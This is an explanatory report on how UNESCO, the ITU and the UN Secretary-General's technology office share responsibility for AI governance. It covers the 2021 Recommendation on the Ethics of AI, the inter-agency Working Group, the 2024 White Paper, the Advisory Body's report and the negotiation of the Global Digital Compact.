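# UNESCO's role in United Nations AI governance, alongside the ITU and the Secretary-General

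## What are UNESCO, the ITU and the Secretary-General each responsible for on AI?

The United Nations has no single body in charge of artificial intelligence. *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025), a paper by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for a UN commission, counted 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2024, reported by 53 bodies. Most of these bodies deal with AI within one field, such as health or farming, but UNESCO, the ITU and the Secretary-General claim a wider role. UNESCO, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization in Paris, is responsible for an AI ethics standard that its member states adopted in 2021. The ITU, in Geneva, develops technical standards and trains people to use AI. The Secretary-General, who runs the UN's central administration (the UN Secretariat) from New York, can call governments together and has his own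 technology office. None of the three can impose AI rules on a government or give orders to the other two.

### Specialised agencies and the Secretary-General

UNESCO and the ITU are specialised agencies. Each has its own treaty, member states, budget and elected head, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. Two articles of the 1945 UN Charter, both reprinted in the UN Chief Executives Board's *The Constitutional Background*, set out this arrangement. Under Article 57, governments create such agencies through separate treaties and then link them to the UN. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a body of elected member states, negotiates the terms with each agency, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, approves them. The Council may then coordinate the agencies' work "through consultation with and recommendations to such agencies".

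The Charter's power of coordination is a power to advise, and it belongs to governments. The Secretary-General is the chief administrative officer of the UN itself. UNESCO's staff answer to UNESCO's Director-General, who answers to UNESCO's member states, and the ITU has the same structure. Under their agreements with the UN, both agencies share personnel standards with it and undertake to consult it about budgets and common services, but each agency's members still vote on its budget.

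UNESCO's member states elected Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister, as Director-General in November 2025. The ITU's members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as their secretary-general in Doha in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). The UN's head has the same title, and "the Secretary-General" here always means the UN's. António Guterres holds that post until 31 December 2026. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), the Security Council had held ten straw polls by early December without settling on a successor.

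Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, heads the Secretary-General's technology office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The programme for ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* listed him in that post in September. The Secretary-General appoints the head of ODET, so Guterres's successor could replace Gill, but could not replace El-Enany at UNESCO or Bogdan-Martin at the ITU.

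### What the Chief Executives Board can decide

The heads of the UN's organisations meet on the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the Secretary-General chairs. In *Coordination with other UN Mechanisms*, the board describes its job as supporting the coordinating role of the UN's intergovernmental bodies, and it reports to the Economic and Social Council every year. Much of its policy work goes first to the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), which meets twice a year. According to the committee's terms of reference (UN Chief Executives Board, 2021), its members are senior staff whose executive heads have authorised them to make decisions on their behalf. The Secretary-General, as chair of the board, appoints the committee's chair for a two-year term.

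These two bodies can approve a common strategy, set up a working group, or agree which organisation will coordinate a piece of work. A decision commits UNESCO because its own representative agreed to it. The chair can shape the agenda and press for agreement, but he cannot rewrite an agency's treaty or redirect its money. The agency heads together cannot create obligations for governments either.

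The board's members keep some freedom to stay out of its plans. According to a footnote from 2019, when the board endorsed a UN-wide plan on AI that year, the International Monetary Fund opted out, citing the scope of its mandate and its specific legal status. The plan went ahead without it. The Fund is an extreme case, since its agreement with the UN is looser than UNESCO's or the ITU's, and one abstention is weak evidence of how other members would behave. But the looser terms concern personnel and administration. On policy, UNESCO and the ITU answer to their own governing bodies, much as the Fund does.

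### UNESCO and the ethics of AI

UNESCO's founding treaty dates from 1945, before AI existed as a field, and covers education, science, culture and communication. UNESCO therefore needed a decision from its members to take up AI. In November 2019 the General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, asked the organisation to prepare a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Director-General then appointed 24 experts, who served in a personal capacity and produced a first draft by May 2020, according to *artificial intelligence*, the UN Chief Executives Board's history of its work on the subject. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) in November 2021.

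The Recommendation is non-binding. Under UNESCO's constitution, a convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority and is not ratified. Member states must submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and must report on what they have done about it, but they have no legal duty to comply with it and face no court or penalty if they don't.

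The Recommendation sets out four broad values, beginning with human rights and human dignity, and derives ten principles from them, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. It then covers eleven policy areas, including data, the environment, education and health. Under the Recommendation, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO helps governments apply the text mainly with two tools. The readiness assessment, carried out with the government, reviews a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, such as one a ministry is about to buy.

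UNESCO has a text, negotiated by governments, on what AI should respect across many fields. That breadth strengthens its claim to a role in AI governance but also causes some friction, because health, labour and telecommunications have UN agencies of their own.

### The ITU and the technology itself

The ITU began in 1865 as a union of states that wanted to connect their telegraph networks. Today it allocates radio frequencies, develops technical standards for networks, and helps poorer countries get connected. Its AI work grew out of this role. The ITU dates that work from 2017, when it started AI for Good, its AI summit and programme. Its members gave the work its own basis in 2022, when their highest conference, meeting in Bucharest, adopted Resolution 214 on AI as it relates to telecommunications and information technology. A second resolution, adopted in New Delhi in 2024, deals with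 AI standards.

The ITU says it had more than 470 AI standards published or in development in late 2025, though this count doesn't show how many companies follow them. Most cover subjects close to its traditional work in telecommunications. Its study groups work on using AI to manage networks and monitor the radio spectrum, and on measuring the energy that AI systems use. The ITU has also moved further from that traditional work by working with two other standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, on how to establish whether a picture or video is authentic, which relates to UNESCO's interest in reliable information.

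The ITU also calls many of its technical standards "Recommendations", and these too are voluntary unless a national law or a contract requires them. Engineers can build equipment to an ITU standard and test whether it conforms, while a minister applying UNESCO's principle of fairness still has to decide what it requires of, for example, a welfare office.

Governments seem content to keep the ITU on this course. At the Doha conference that re-elected Bogdan-Martin, they agreed to advance AI standards over the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

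### Who led on what in 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) endorsed *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), a plan for helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. The ITU had coordinated the drafting, starting from a paper it had commissioned from the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard. The CEB named the ITU lead agency and "institutional focal point" for carrying out the plan.

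The ITU's role as lead was limited to coordinating volunteers for the plan's various parts, and the first step was to find out which UN bodies were interested in which parts. Lead agencies also had to link their strategies with the UN's development work in individual countries, a duty the HLCP had stressed at its April meeting (UN Chief Executives Board, 2019).

A year later, while the 24 experts were drafting, UNESCO led the HLCP's work to gather comments from across the UN system, which the HLCP approved at a meeting in July 2020. UNESCO was therefore in charge of collecting the advice given to its own expert group. Other agencies had a say in the draft this way, but UNESCO's member states decided the final wording.

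As a first approximation, the ITU handles capacity and UNESCO handles ethics. The executives divided the job of coordinating this way, but the subjects themselves overlapped. The 2019 plan made the ethical development of AI one of its three priorities, and one of its nine commitments was to maintain strong ethical and human rights guardrails. Another concerned education and training, UNESCO's oldest area of work.

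### The Secretary-General's technology office

The Secretary-General relies on his ability to convene, because he has no treaty on education or telecommunications to act under. He can put a question before governments, appoint experts to study it, and bring companies and campaigners into the discussion. Guterres set up a permanent technology office to support this role.

The idea of a technology envoy came from a panel on digital cooperation that Guterres had set up. In June 2019 the panel suggested an envoy who might spot problems early and advise the Secretary-General. More ambitiously, it suggested that the envoy might also coordinate the digital work of UN bodies. Guterres's own plan, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, gave the envoy a narrower coordinating role. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*,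 the envoy was to advise the UN's senior leadership and be a "first port of call" for governments, companies and others who wanted to deal with the UN on technology. The envoy would coordinate only the plan itself, "with full respect for the mandates of different United Nations entities". Guterres appointed Gill to the job in June 2022.

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 24 December, the General Assembly strengthened the envoy's office by deciding to turn it into ODET from the start of 2025, so it no longer depended on the Secretary-General's initiative alone. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* describes follow-up to the Compact, including its decisions on AI governance, as a key focus of the office. ODET also works on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that a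 government can build its online services on.

ODET's relation to the agencies was less clear. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* quotes the General Assembly's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which wanted the office's coordinating functions "clearly and comprehensively" mapped out and delineated. The committee recommended a phased start and opposed ten new posts because it thought converting existing ones would be enough for the time being. The UN's budget proposal for 2026 did include additional resources for the office.

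The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now presents itself as the UN's system-wide focal point for digital and emerging technologies. The ITU has been the focal point for the 2019 plan on AI capacity since the board adopted it. Both can hold the role, because a focal point receives questions but has no authority over how other bodies answer them. Governments may still be unsure which one to contact.

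### One ministry, several advisers

The mandates of the ITU and UNESCO fit together fairly well when, for example, an education ministry in a poor country wants help with AI in its schools. If many of the schools have no internet connection, the ITU is an obvious partner, because its Giga project, run with the children's agency UNICEF, works to connect schools. For help with what pupils should learn about AI, or what teachers need to know before they use it in class, the ministry would more naturally turn to UNESCO, which published frameworks of AI skills for students and for teachers in 2024.

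The bodies' responsibilities overlap on training and child safety. The ITU runs an AI Skills Coalition for learners including policymakers and professionals, which aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. On child safety, UNESCO's Recommendation covers privacy and education, while the ITU has begun drafting a joint statement with the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child on protecting children as AI is used.

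The overlap is clearest if the government decides to include schools in a national AI strategy. UNESCO's readiness assessment is meant to inform such a strategy, and the 2019 plan that the ITU led also included advice on national AI strategies. In September 2026, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched a Blueprint for National AI Strategies, an online platform and method for taking a government from its first mandate to an adopted and costed plan. Lesotho was the first country to use it.

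These offers can differ. Lesotho's work with ODET starts from access to computing power, under tight limits on energy and water, whereas a UNESCO assessment focuses more on law and rights. A large government could use both, but a small ministry, with perhaps a handful of officials who know the subject, might have to answer similar questions twice. Nobody at the UN can assign the ministry to one adviser, so either the ministry chooses or the organisations agree among themselves who does what. UNESCO and the ITU began leading a joint working group on AI in 2020 partly to reach such agreements.

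## How do UNESCO and the ITU share the lead on AI?

UNESCO and the ITU jointly lead one UN-wide group on AI, the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Working Group), and each also runs its own international forum. They have had equal standing in the Working Group since 2020. At first they co-chaired it and reported to the High-level Committee on Programmes. Since late 2025 the Working Group has been outside that committee, and the two agencies have acted as its secretariat. The ITU has the stronger position outside the Working Group. It owns AI for Good and co-chairs a second UN group, on digital technologies, in which UNESCO helps lead only the part on AI.

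### How the Working Group began

In July 2020, the HLCP approved the UN system's comments on UNESCO's draft Recommendation. It was also starting to consider what the UN itself should do about the ethics of AI. A drafting group led by UNESCO had prepared proposals, which the committee planned to discuss further at its next session (UN Chief Executives Board, 2020). At that session, in October 2020, the committee created the Working Group, which brought together UNESCO's work on ethics and the ITU's work on capacity. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* calls these the UN's "ethical and technological pillars".

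The group first met in March 2021. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists the four tasks in the group's terms of reference: exchanging information within the UN, strengthening the UN's own capacity, adding to existing efforts, and helping UN bodies cooperate when they train and advise governments. Smaller teams took on subjects such as procurement, justice and education. The group had over 40 member bodies in 2024 and has over 50 today.

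Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, and Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, co-chaired the group. Ramos had moderated the July 2020 discussion of the draft Recommendation. By October 2025 Max Kendrick, AI coordinator and senior adviser in the Director-General's office, was presenting the group's work for UNESCO. The job had thus moved from one of UNESCO's programme departments to the Director-General's office.

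### Ten principles for the UN's own use of AI

UNESCO's Recommendation addresses governments, but UN bodies also use AI. The World Food Programme, for example, uses it to map where people are at risk of getting too few vitamins and minerals. The Working Group's first main product was the Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System, which adapted the Recommendation to UN bodies' use of AI.

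In plain words, the ten principles ask UN bodies to:

- avoid causing harm
- use AI only for a stated purpose, and only where it is needed and in proportion
- keep their systems safe and secure
- treat people fairly, without discriminating
- make sure that their use of AI is sustainable
- respect privacy and look after the data they hold
- leave people free to decide, and in a position to oversee the system
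- be open about how a system works and able to explain its results
- make sure that someone answers for what the system does
- include a wide range of people and let them take part

For the food programme's maps, the second principle would mean stating what the maps are for and why the job needs AI, and the seventh would mean keeping people in charge of the decisions based on them.

UNESCO led this work with the Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations*. The ITU did not lead it. The UN Chief Executives Board (2022) reported that the HLCP considered the draft in July 2022 under Guy Ryder, then head of the International Labour Organization. The HLCP approved the draft, and the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed the principles that September.

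This was a gain for UNESCO because bodies that do not answer to it accepted a version of its text for their own work. But the principles are guidance, and each organisation still has to turn them into internal rules. Two years later the Working Group recommended that UN bodies "put in place or update" their internal AI policies, so some probably had none. By then, a task force under the CEB's committee on management had begun work on a model policy.

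### The White Paper on AI governance

In October 2023 the HLCP and the committee on management asked the Working Group which existing UN institutions and rules could help govern AI. The group answered in the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024, "the White Paper"). The HLCP approved it in March 2024 and offered it to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General had appointed.

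The Working Group surveyed 45 UN bodies, interviewed ten of them, and read outside research. The ten either worked on AI governance or had dealt with similar problems in other fields. Together, the surveyed bodies named over 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or a closely related subject.

That count includes human rights treaties, labour standards, and texts on copyright, patents and cybersecurity, some binding and some voluntary. Some already apply to digital technology, while others would apply to AI only if governments extended them. The group said it was not judging the quality of the instruments or comparing them with rules made elsewhere. The count therefore gives an idea of how much existing law touches AI, but it does not measure how well that law restrains companies or government ministries.

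In the paper, UNESCO's Recommendation comes first among the instruments written specifically for AI. The group described it as a comprehensive framework and noted that 193 member states had adopted it. Five other UN bodies, including the World Health Organization and UNICEF, also had instruments aimed directly at AI governance, and the ITU had its technical standards. UNESCO co-led the paper, so its prominence there proves little. Better evidence comes from the HLCP's debate on AI governance in March 2024, recorded in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). Participants strongly agreed that AI governance should be anchored in the UN Charter, human rights and international law, and the Recommendation was raised as a further suggestion.

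The White Paper mainly advised building on what the UN already had. The group wanted a network of existing institutions to carry out different functions, such as research, standard-setting and monitoring, because new international law takes years to negotiate while AI changes quickly, and because different industries need different rules. It was also wary of copying the agencies for aviation, shipping and nuclear energy. Those agencies offer lessons on audits and inspections, but AI is far more dispersed, and a compressed model can run on an ordinary laptop.

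These arguments are sensible, but they came from a survey of existing UN bodies, which were unlikely to recommend a new institution to replace them.

The group's more specific recommendations included presenting all the UN's AI instruments as one "toolbox", so that governments could see what was available. It wanted UN bodies to hire more AI specialists and to set up "sandboxes", controlled settings where governments and others could try out methods of assessing AI risks. It left open whether the UN could play any part in dealing with existential risks from AI or complex attacks using AI.

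In an annex on risks, the group wrote that hundreds of sets of AI principles had appeared within a few years, and that there was concern about the lack of effective accountability and redress. This criticism also applies to UNESCO, whose Recommendation gives a person harmed by an AI system nowhere to complain.

### The AI Resource Hub

The toolbox idea led to something more modest, a public directory called the UN AI Resource Hub. UNESCO, the ITU and the UN Development Programme built it for the Working Group and launched it on 15 December 2025. According to the ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*, it opened with over 750 AI initiatives from more than 50 UN bodies. Users can search by region, sector or theme and follow links to specialised sites such as UNESCO's Global AI Ethics Observatory. The ITU told its governing council that the Hub held over 800 projects by 2026.

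The Hub should make it easier for a ministry or another UN body to notice when two agencies are offering the same help, but the agencies still decide what to do about it.

UNESCO co-developed the Hub, but the ITU has the larger role in it. The ITU collects the annual reports on UN AI projects from which the Hub grew, and it manages both the underlying data and the AI for Good website, which hosts the Hub.

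### Why the group left the HLCP

The change in the Working Group's status took a year. In October 2024, two weeks after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, Ramos and Lamanauskas brought the HLCP a plan for the group's next 12 months. Members agreed to continue the group for that period but wanted a narrower plan, with a few activities that it could finish within the year, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). They suggested that the group concentrate on coordination and leave operational work and dealings with governments to other forums. They also asked how the plan fitted with the coordinating office that the Compact had proposed.

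The co-chairs held two rounds of consultations, and the committee approved a revised plan in March 2025. At the HLCP's April meeting, its chair, Inger Andersen of the UN Environment Programme, announced that the AI group's mandate would not run beyond the autumn. She reported that the Secretary-General, as chair of the CEB, had given advice during the consultations. He thought it "logical" to work through his technology office (ODET) and a separate Working Group on Digital Technologies, given the new mechanisms that followed the Compact. He also noted that the AI group was temporary and focused internally. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-ninth session* (2025) also records his appreciation of the group's work, particularly on ethics and capacity-building.

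Andersen expected coordination on AI to continue outside the HLCP, notably in a sub-group of the Working Group on Digital Technologies that the ITU, UNESCO and ODET lead together. UNESCO and the ITU also proposed keeping the AI group as a stand-alone body when Kendrick and Lamanauskas presented its final report in Vienna that October. By then the General Assembly had named the AI group as one source of support for its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI.

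The proposal "found strong support", according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). But the committee formally decided only to take note of the final report and end the group's mandate under the HLCP. It did not itself set up the successor or approve any rules for it. The recorded reason for ending the mandate applied to the HLCP's subsidiary groups in general, which are temporary and serve internal coordination. Members voiced no complaint about how UNESCO and the ITU had led the group, and thanked them both.

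By December 2025, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) described the group as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as joint secretariat. The co-chairs had promised in Vienna to consult members on new terms of reference. Neither agency appears to have published new terms by early December 2026, and ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* still describes the group's work in nearly the same words as the four tasks of 2021.

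The missing terms matter more for supervision than for daily work. While the group belonged to the HLCP, the committee could send back a plan it found too broad, as it did in 2024. It is unclear who could do that now.

The newer sub-group has taken on the follow-up to the Compact's provisions on AI. It regularly meets jointly with the older group, so many of the same officials probably take part in both. UNESCO co-leads both groups. But the ITU and ODET also co-chair the parent Working Group on Digital Technologies, which has five sub-groups, and UNESCO does not. UNESCO therefore no longer has an equal role when a question about AI becomes one about digital policy in general.

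### AI for Good and UNESCO's Global Forum

AI for Good belongs to the ITU, with more than 50 UN bodies, including UNESCO, as partners. It has grown from a summit into a year-round programme with start-up competitions, robotics contests for young people, training, and an online network of over 43,000 members. The ITU wants a network of supporters to help fund this work, and it already relies partly on outside money for its AI projects more generally. Japan, for instance, funds AI training in Asia and the Pacific, and the European Union sponsors a course on AI governance.

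Much of UNESCO and the ITU's joint work is practical. They have taught a course, "AI for the Public Sector", and scheduled another run for Nairobi in May 2026. The ITU has been drafting a statement on AI and child protection, which UNESCO and other agencies are due to sign. The two also produced the Hub, which is on the AI for Good site.

The two agencies also meet at the AI for Good summit, because the ITU now holds it alongside events of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN digital process in which both have leading roles. The 2025 events drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. In July 2026 the summit and the WSIS Forum were part of a "Geneva Digital Week" with over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). These figures cover all the events, so attendance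 at AI for Good alone was lower. The first UN dialogue of governments on AI took place in the same week, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings.

UNESCO's own event is the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. A different government hosts it each time, including Slovenia in 2024 and Thailand in 2025. Ministers, officials, researchers, campaigners and companies discuss how countries apply the Recommendation. AI for Good, in Geneva, is broader and more commercial, so it would suit a start-up seeking partners for a flood-prediction tool. An official who has just finished a UNESCO readiness assessment would learn more at the Global Forum.

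The events complement each other in principle, and in 2024 Lamanauskas named both as places where the Working Group could meet people from outside the UN. But AI for Good also covers governance. At the 2025 summit the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" for ministers and other senior officials, with a French and an Emirati co-chair, and followed it with an annual report on AI governance. UNESCO was at most one of some 50 UN partners in that discussion, although it has its own standard on the subject. In a briefing for member states, the ITU lists the Working Group under AI for Good's standards and policy activities, though it credits both agencies there (ITU, 2026).

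### Is the ITU moving into UNESCO's field?

The AI for Good Global Commission of July 2026 (Aragba-Akpore, 2026, *AI beckons to everyone everywhere*) may give the ITU another platform for debating the purposes of AI, which is close to UNESCO's subject. The Commission is named after an ITU programme whose theme, using AI for good, reaches well beyond telecommunications. But it doesn't change either agency's mandate, since only their member states can do that.

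At their November 2026 conference in Doha, the ITU's member states agreed on priorities that put AI standards alongside network resilience and connectivity, two of the ITU's oldest concerns. They did not use the conference to give the ITU a role with UNESCO in writing AI ethics.

The overlap is more likely to grow through the standards themselves. In December 2025 the ITU, ISO and the IEC adopted a declaration in Seoul on responsible AI. One of the ITU's study groups is working on ways to test AI models and measure how trustworthy they are. On 9 July 2026 the ITU (2026) announced a group to develop frameworks for digital identity and for keeping AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, "trustworthy and accountable".

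Accountability is also one of UNESCO's principles, though the two agencies approach it differently. If a hospital lets an AI agent book appointments, an ITU standard might specify how the agent proves which patient it is acting for and what record it keeps. UNESCO's Recommendation bears on whether the hospital should use the agent at all, and on who must answer to a patient the agent wrongly turns away. Whether anyone can answer that patient will depend partly on what the engineers choose to record, so UNESCO has a reason to take part in the ITU's work before the standard is finished.

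## How did the Secretary-General's advisory body and the Global Digital Compact affect UNESCO?

Both processes recognised UNESCO's work on AI, but neither gave it new authority. The High-level Advisory Body on AI used a survey led by UNESCO and the ITU, and concluded that the UN needed an AI office under the Secretary-General. An early draft of the Global Digital Compact would have committed governments to adhere to UNESCO's Recommendation, but the text adopted in September 2024 only commits them to take it into account. UNESCO has a more secure role in the older WSIS process, which the General Assembly renewed in December 2025.

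### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023, with just under 40 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity. Their interim report, in December 2023, set out five principles for governing AI and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, just before governments met to adopt the Compact. Its seven recommendations were:

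- a scientific panel that would report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, between governments and other parties
- an exchange where standards organisations could compare definitions and look for gaps
- a network of training centres sharing expertise, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
- a common framework for the data used to train AI
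- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six

The members also considered an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce. Guterres had suggested a similar body in 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The members decided that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. As a result, UNESCO did not face a rival with its own treaty and budget. The proposed office would report to the Secretary-General and borrow some of its staff from agencies, including UNESCO and the ITU.

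### How UNESCO reached the Advisory Body

UNESCO's main route to the Advisory Body was the White Paper. The paper's preliminary findings went to the body in December 2023 through the office of the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The body published its interim report that same month, so the findings probably came too late to change it much.

In March 2024 Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined a meeting of the HLCP by video. Agency representatives encouraged the Advisory Body to draw on the White Paper. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, Thigo saw a role for the UN system particularly in sector-specific uses of AI. That role suits a health or farming agency better than UNESCO, whose Recommendation covers many sectors. Thigo was also interested in how governments short of money could pay for data, computing power and skilled people.

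Andersen, the committee's chair, stressed that the committee's work on the White Paper was separate from the work of the Advisory Body, which the Secretary-General had started. This meant that the agencies could supply evidence, but the Advisory Body would draw its own conclusions.

### What the final report took from the White Paper

Ramos, UNESCO's co-chair of the Working Group, was pleased with the final report. In October 2024 she told the HLCP that it drew on the White Paper's analysis to make "rich references" to existing UN instruments (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024).

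The Advisory Body took its inventory of UN texts from the White Paper. The inventory lists 27 instruments in particular fields that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. The Advisory Body also gave UNESCO's Recommendation unusual standing, identifying it and two General Assembly resolutions as the only AI governance initiatives that could be truly global in reach. It counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

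UNESCO also appears in many of the practical passages. The Advisory Body suggested that governments keep using UNESCO's readiness assessment, that UNESCO and the ITU help staff the scientific panel, and that UNESCO's ethics forum be one of several places for wider discussion. It proposed a steering committee led jointly by UNESCO, the AI office, the ITU, the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and others. On standards, though, it wanted the ITU to lead a first summit with other standards organisations, and UNESCO only to take part. None of the seven recommendations mentions UNESCO, and UNESCO's own Recommendation appears mainly in footnotes.

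The UN AI Advisory Body's conclusion was a bigger difficulty for UNESCO. The White Paper treated the long list of instruments, which UNESCO had helped to compile, as a reason to build on existing institutions. The Advisory Body used the same list to argue for an office that UNESCO would not control. It said the work had grown up field by field "without an overarching strategy". It also argued that no agency's mandate covered AI comprehensively, and that each agency's contacts in government were just as specialised. UNESCO's were ministries of education, science and culture.

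### The dispute of 2024

The disagreement had reached the press by April 2024. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), published by the development news site Devex, described a "turf war" between the agencies and Gill, who wanted a central role for the UN in AI governance. According to unnamed diplomats, UNESCO and the ITU argued that they already did what he was proposing. No UNESCO or ITU official said so on the record in the article, so "war" may be an overstatement, but the complaint matches the White Paper's preference for existing institutions.

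The United States defended the existing agencies against a new UN structure, but did not endorse a larger role for UNESCO. In a confidential paper sent to other governments, which Lynch saw, it called proposals for new panels, funds and other mechanisms premature. It wanted to strengthen existing bodies, and listed UNESCO, the ITU and the UN Development Programme among those already helping countries with AI. But it denied that the UN system should be at the centre of international work on AI. China, by contrast, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance.

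The best argument for a central body was that some problems extend beyond any one agency's remit. Suppose one company's model screens job applicants, marks schoolwork and sorts hospital patients in a dozen countries, and it treats speakers of some languages unfairly. The UN's labour, education and health agencies would each see part of the problem. A central office could bring them together and give governments one place to ask about it. The Advisory Body also expected a single office to cost less than separate organisations supporting each of its proposals.

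The agencies could reply that their joint Working Group already provided the coordination this calls for, and that UNESCO's Recommendation was written for such problems. This argument is stronger for ethical guidance than for diplomacy because, as the UN AI Advisory Body pointed out, the UN had no regular, mandated dialogue on AI governance open to all governments. AI for Good and UNESCO's Global Forum were each one agency's event.

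Supporters of a central body also cited the UN's universal membership. Rules made by a few rich countries leave out most of the world, and rival sets of rules may be incompatible. This is a good reason to prefer the UN to a club such as the G7, but a much weaker reason to place the work in the Secretariat, because almost every country also belongs to UNESCO and the ITU.

The case for relying on existing agencies rested on mandates, expertise and cost. The US paper described the Food and Agriculture Organization as the natural body to consider AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization as the natural body to consider AI and weather forecasts. A new forum might also repeat the work of WSIS or the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies and campaigners. The Advisory Body responded to such concerns by proposing to keep the office small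 and draw on existing staff. This reduces costs, but officials whom UNESCO lends to New York are unavailable for its work in Paris.

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, had a different objection. He told Lynch that he saw an attempt to concentrate governance in the Secretary-General's office, and that experience with the internet favoured spreading it out.

### From the April draft to the adopted Compact

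Governments were already negotiating the Compact. The first draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), is dated 1 April, a week after the Advisory Body briefed them on its ideas. It included a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue, a coordinating office and a fund of $100 million, down from $10 billion in the briefing.

The draft was generous to UNESCO. The changes that matter most to the agencies were these:

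| Subject | Draft of April 2024 | Text adopted in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Governments "commit to adhere" to it | Governments take it into account, as one relevant framework |
| Help with AI skills and policy | Names AI for Good and UNESCO's readiness assessment | Refers to existing UN mechanisms without naming these two |
| The UN's part in AI governance | A "central role" | An important role |
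| Coordination within the UN | A dedicated Secretariat office for coordinating digital technology | An office to "facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms" |

The Compact is a political agreement, so neither version of the first commitment would have created a legal duty. The weaker wording is still a loss for UNESCO. If world leaders had committed to adhere to its text, UNESCO could have asked a government that permitted social scoring to explain the breach. Because leaders promised only to take the text into account, that government can answer that it did so and decided otherwise.

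It is harder to tell whether the agencies gained from the change to the coordinating office. The wording adopted in paragraph 72 suited them, because an office that facilitates has less claim to direct them, and because the "existing mechanisms" could include their own Working Group. Ramos cited the paragraph to the HLCP in October 2024, when she argued for continuing the group. But governments also decided that the new office would build on Gill's. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* lists this among the clarifications in May's second draft. Under the adopted paragraph, which the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* reproduces, the office would take over the envoy's activities and resources, giving the agencies' competitor a permanent place in the UN.

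Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, after difficult negotiations, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Drafts of the Compact went through a "silence procedure", under which a draft stands unless a government objects by a deadline. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, counted more than ten states that objected. At the summit, Russia proposed a late amendment on keeping the UN out of countries' domestic affairs, but it failed.

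UNESCO still appears in the Compact's passage on its Recommendation and in a general acknowledgement of UN bodies that work on digital cooperation, alongside the ITU, UNCTAD and the UN Development Programme. It does not appear in paragraph 72 or in the provisions that create the scientific panel and the dialogue. The Compact therefore acknowledges UNESCO's earlier work but gives it no specific role in the new institutions.

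### What UNESCO had asked for

UNESCO had supported the Compact from an early stage. It sent its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* in April 2023, according to the United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*. In the submission, UNESCO embraced the Secretary-General's initiative and called for a "coherent and coordinated UN effort". It also invoked its "ROAM" principles, which call for an internet that is based on human rights, open, accessible to all, and governed with the participation of many parties.

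The Compact includes all four ideas, but many of those who sent submissions supported them, so their presence is weak evidence of UNESCO's influence. The mention of the Recommendation is better evidence, because that text is UNESCO's own.

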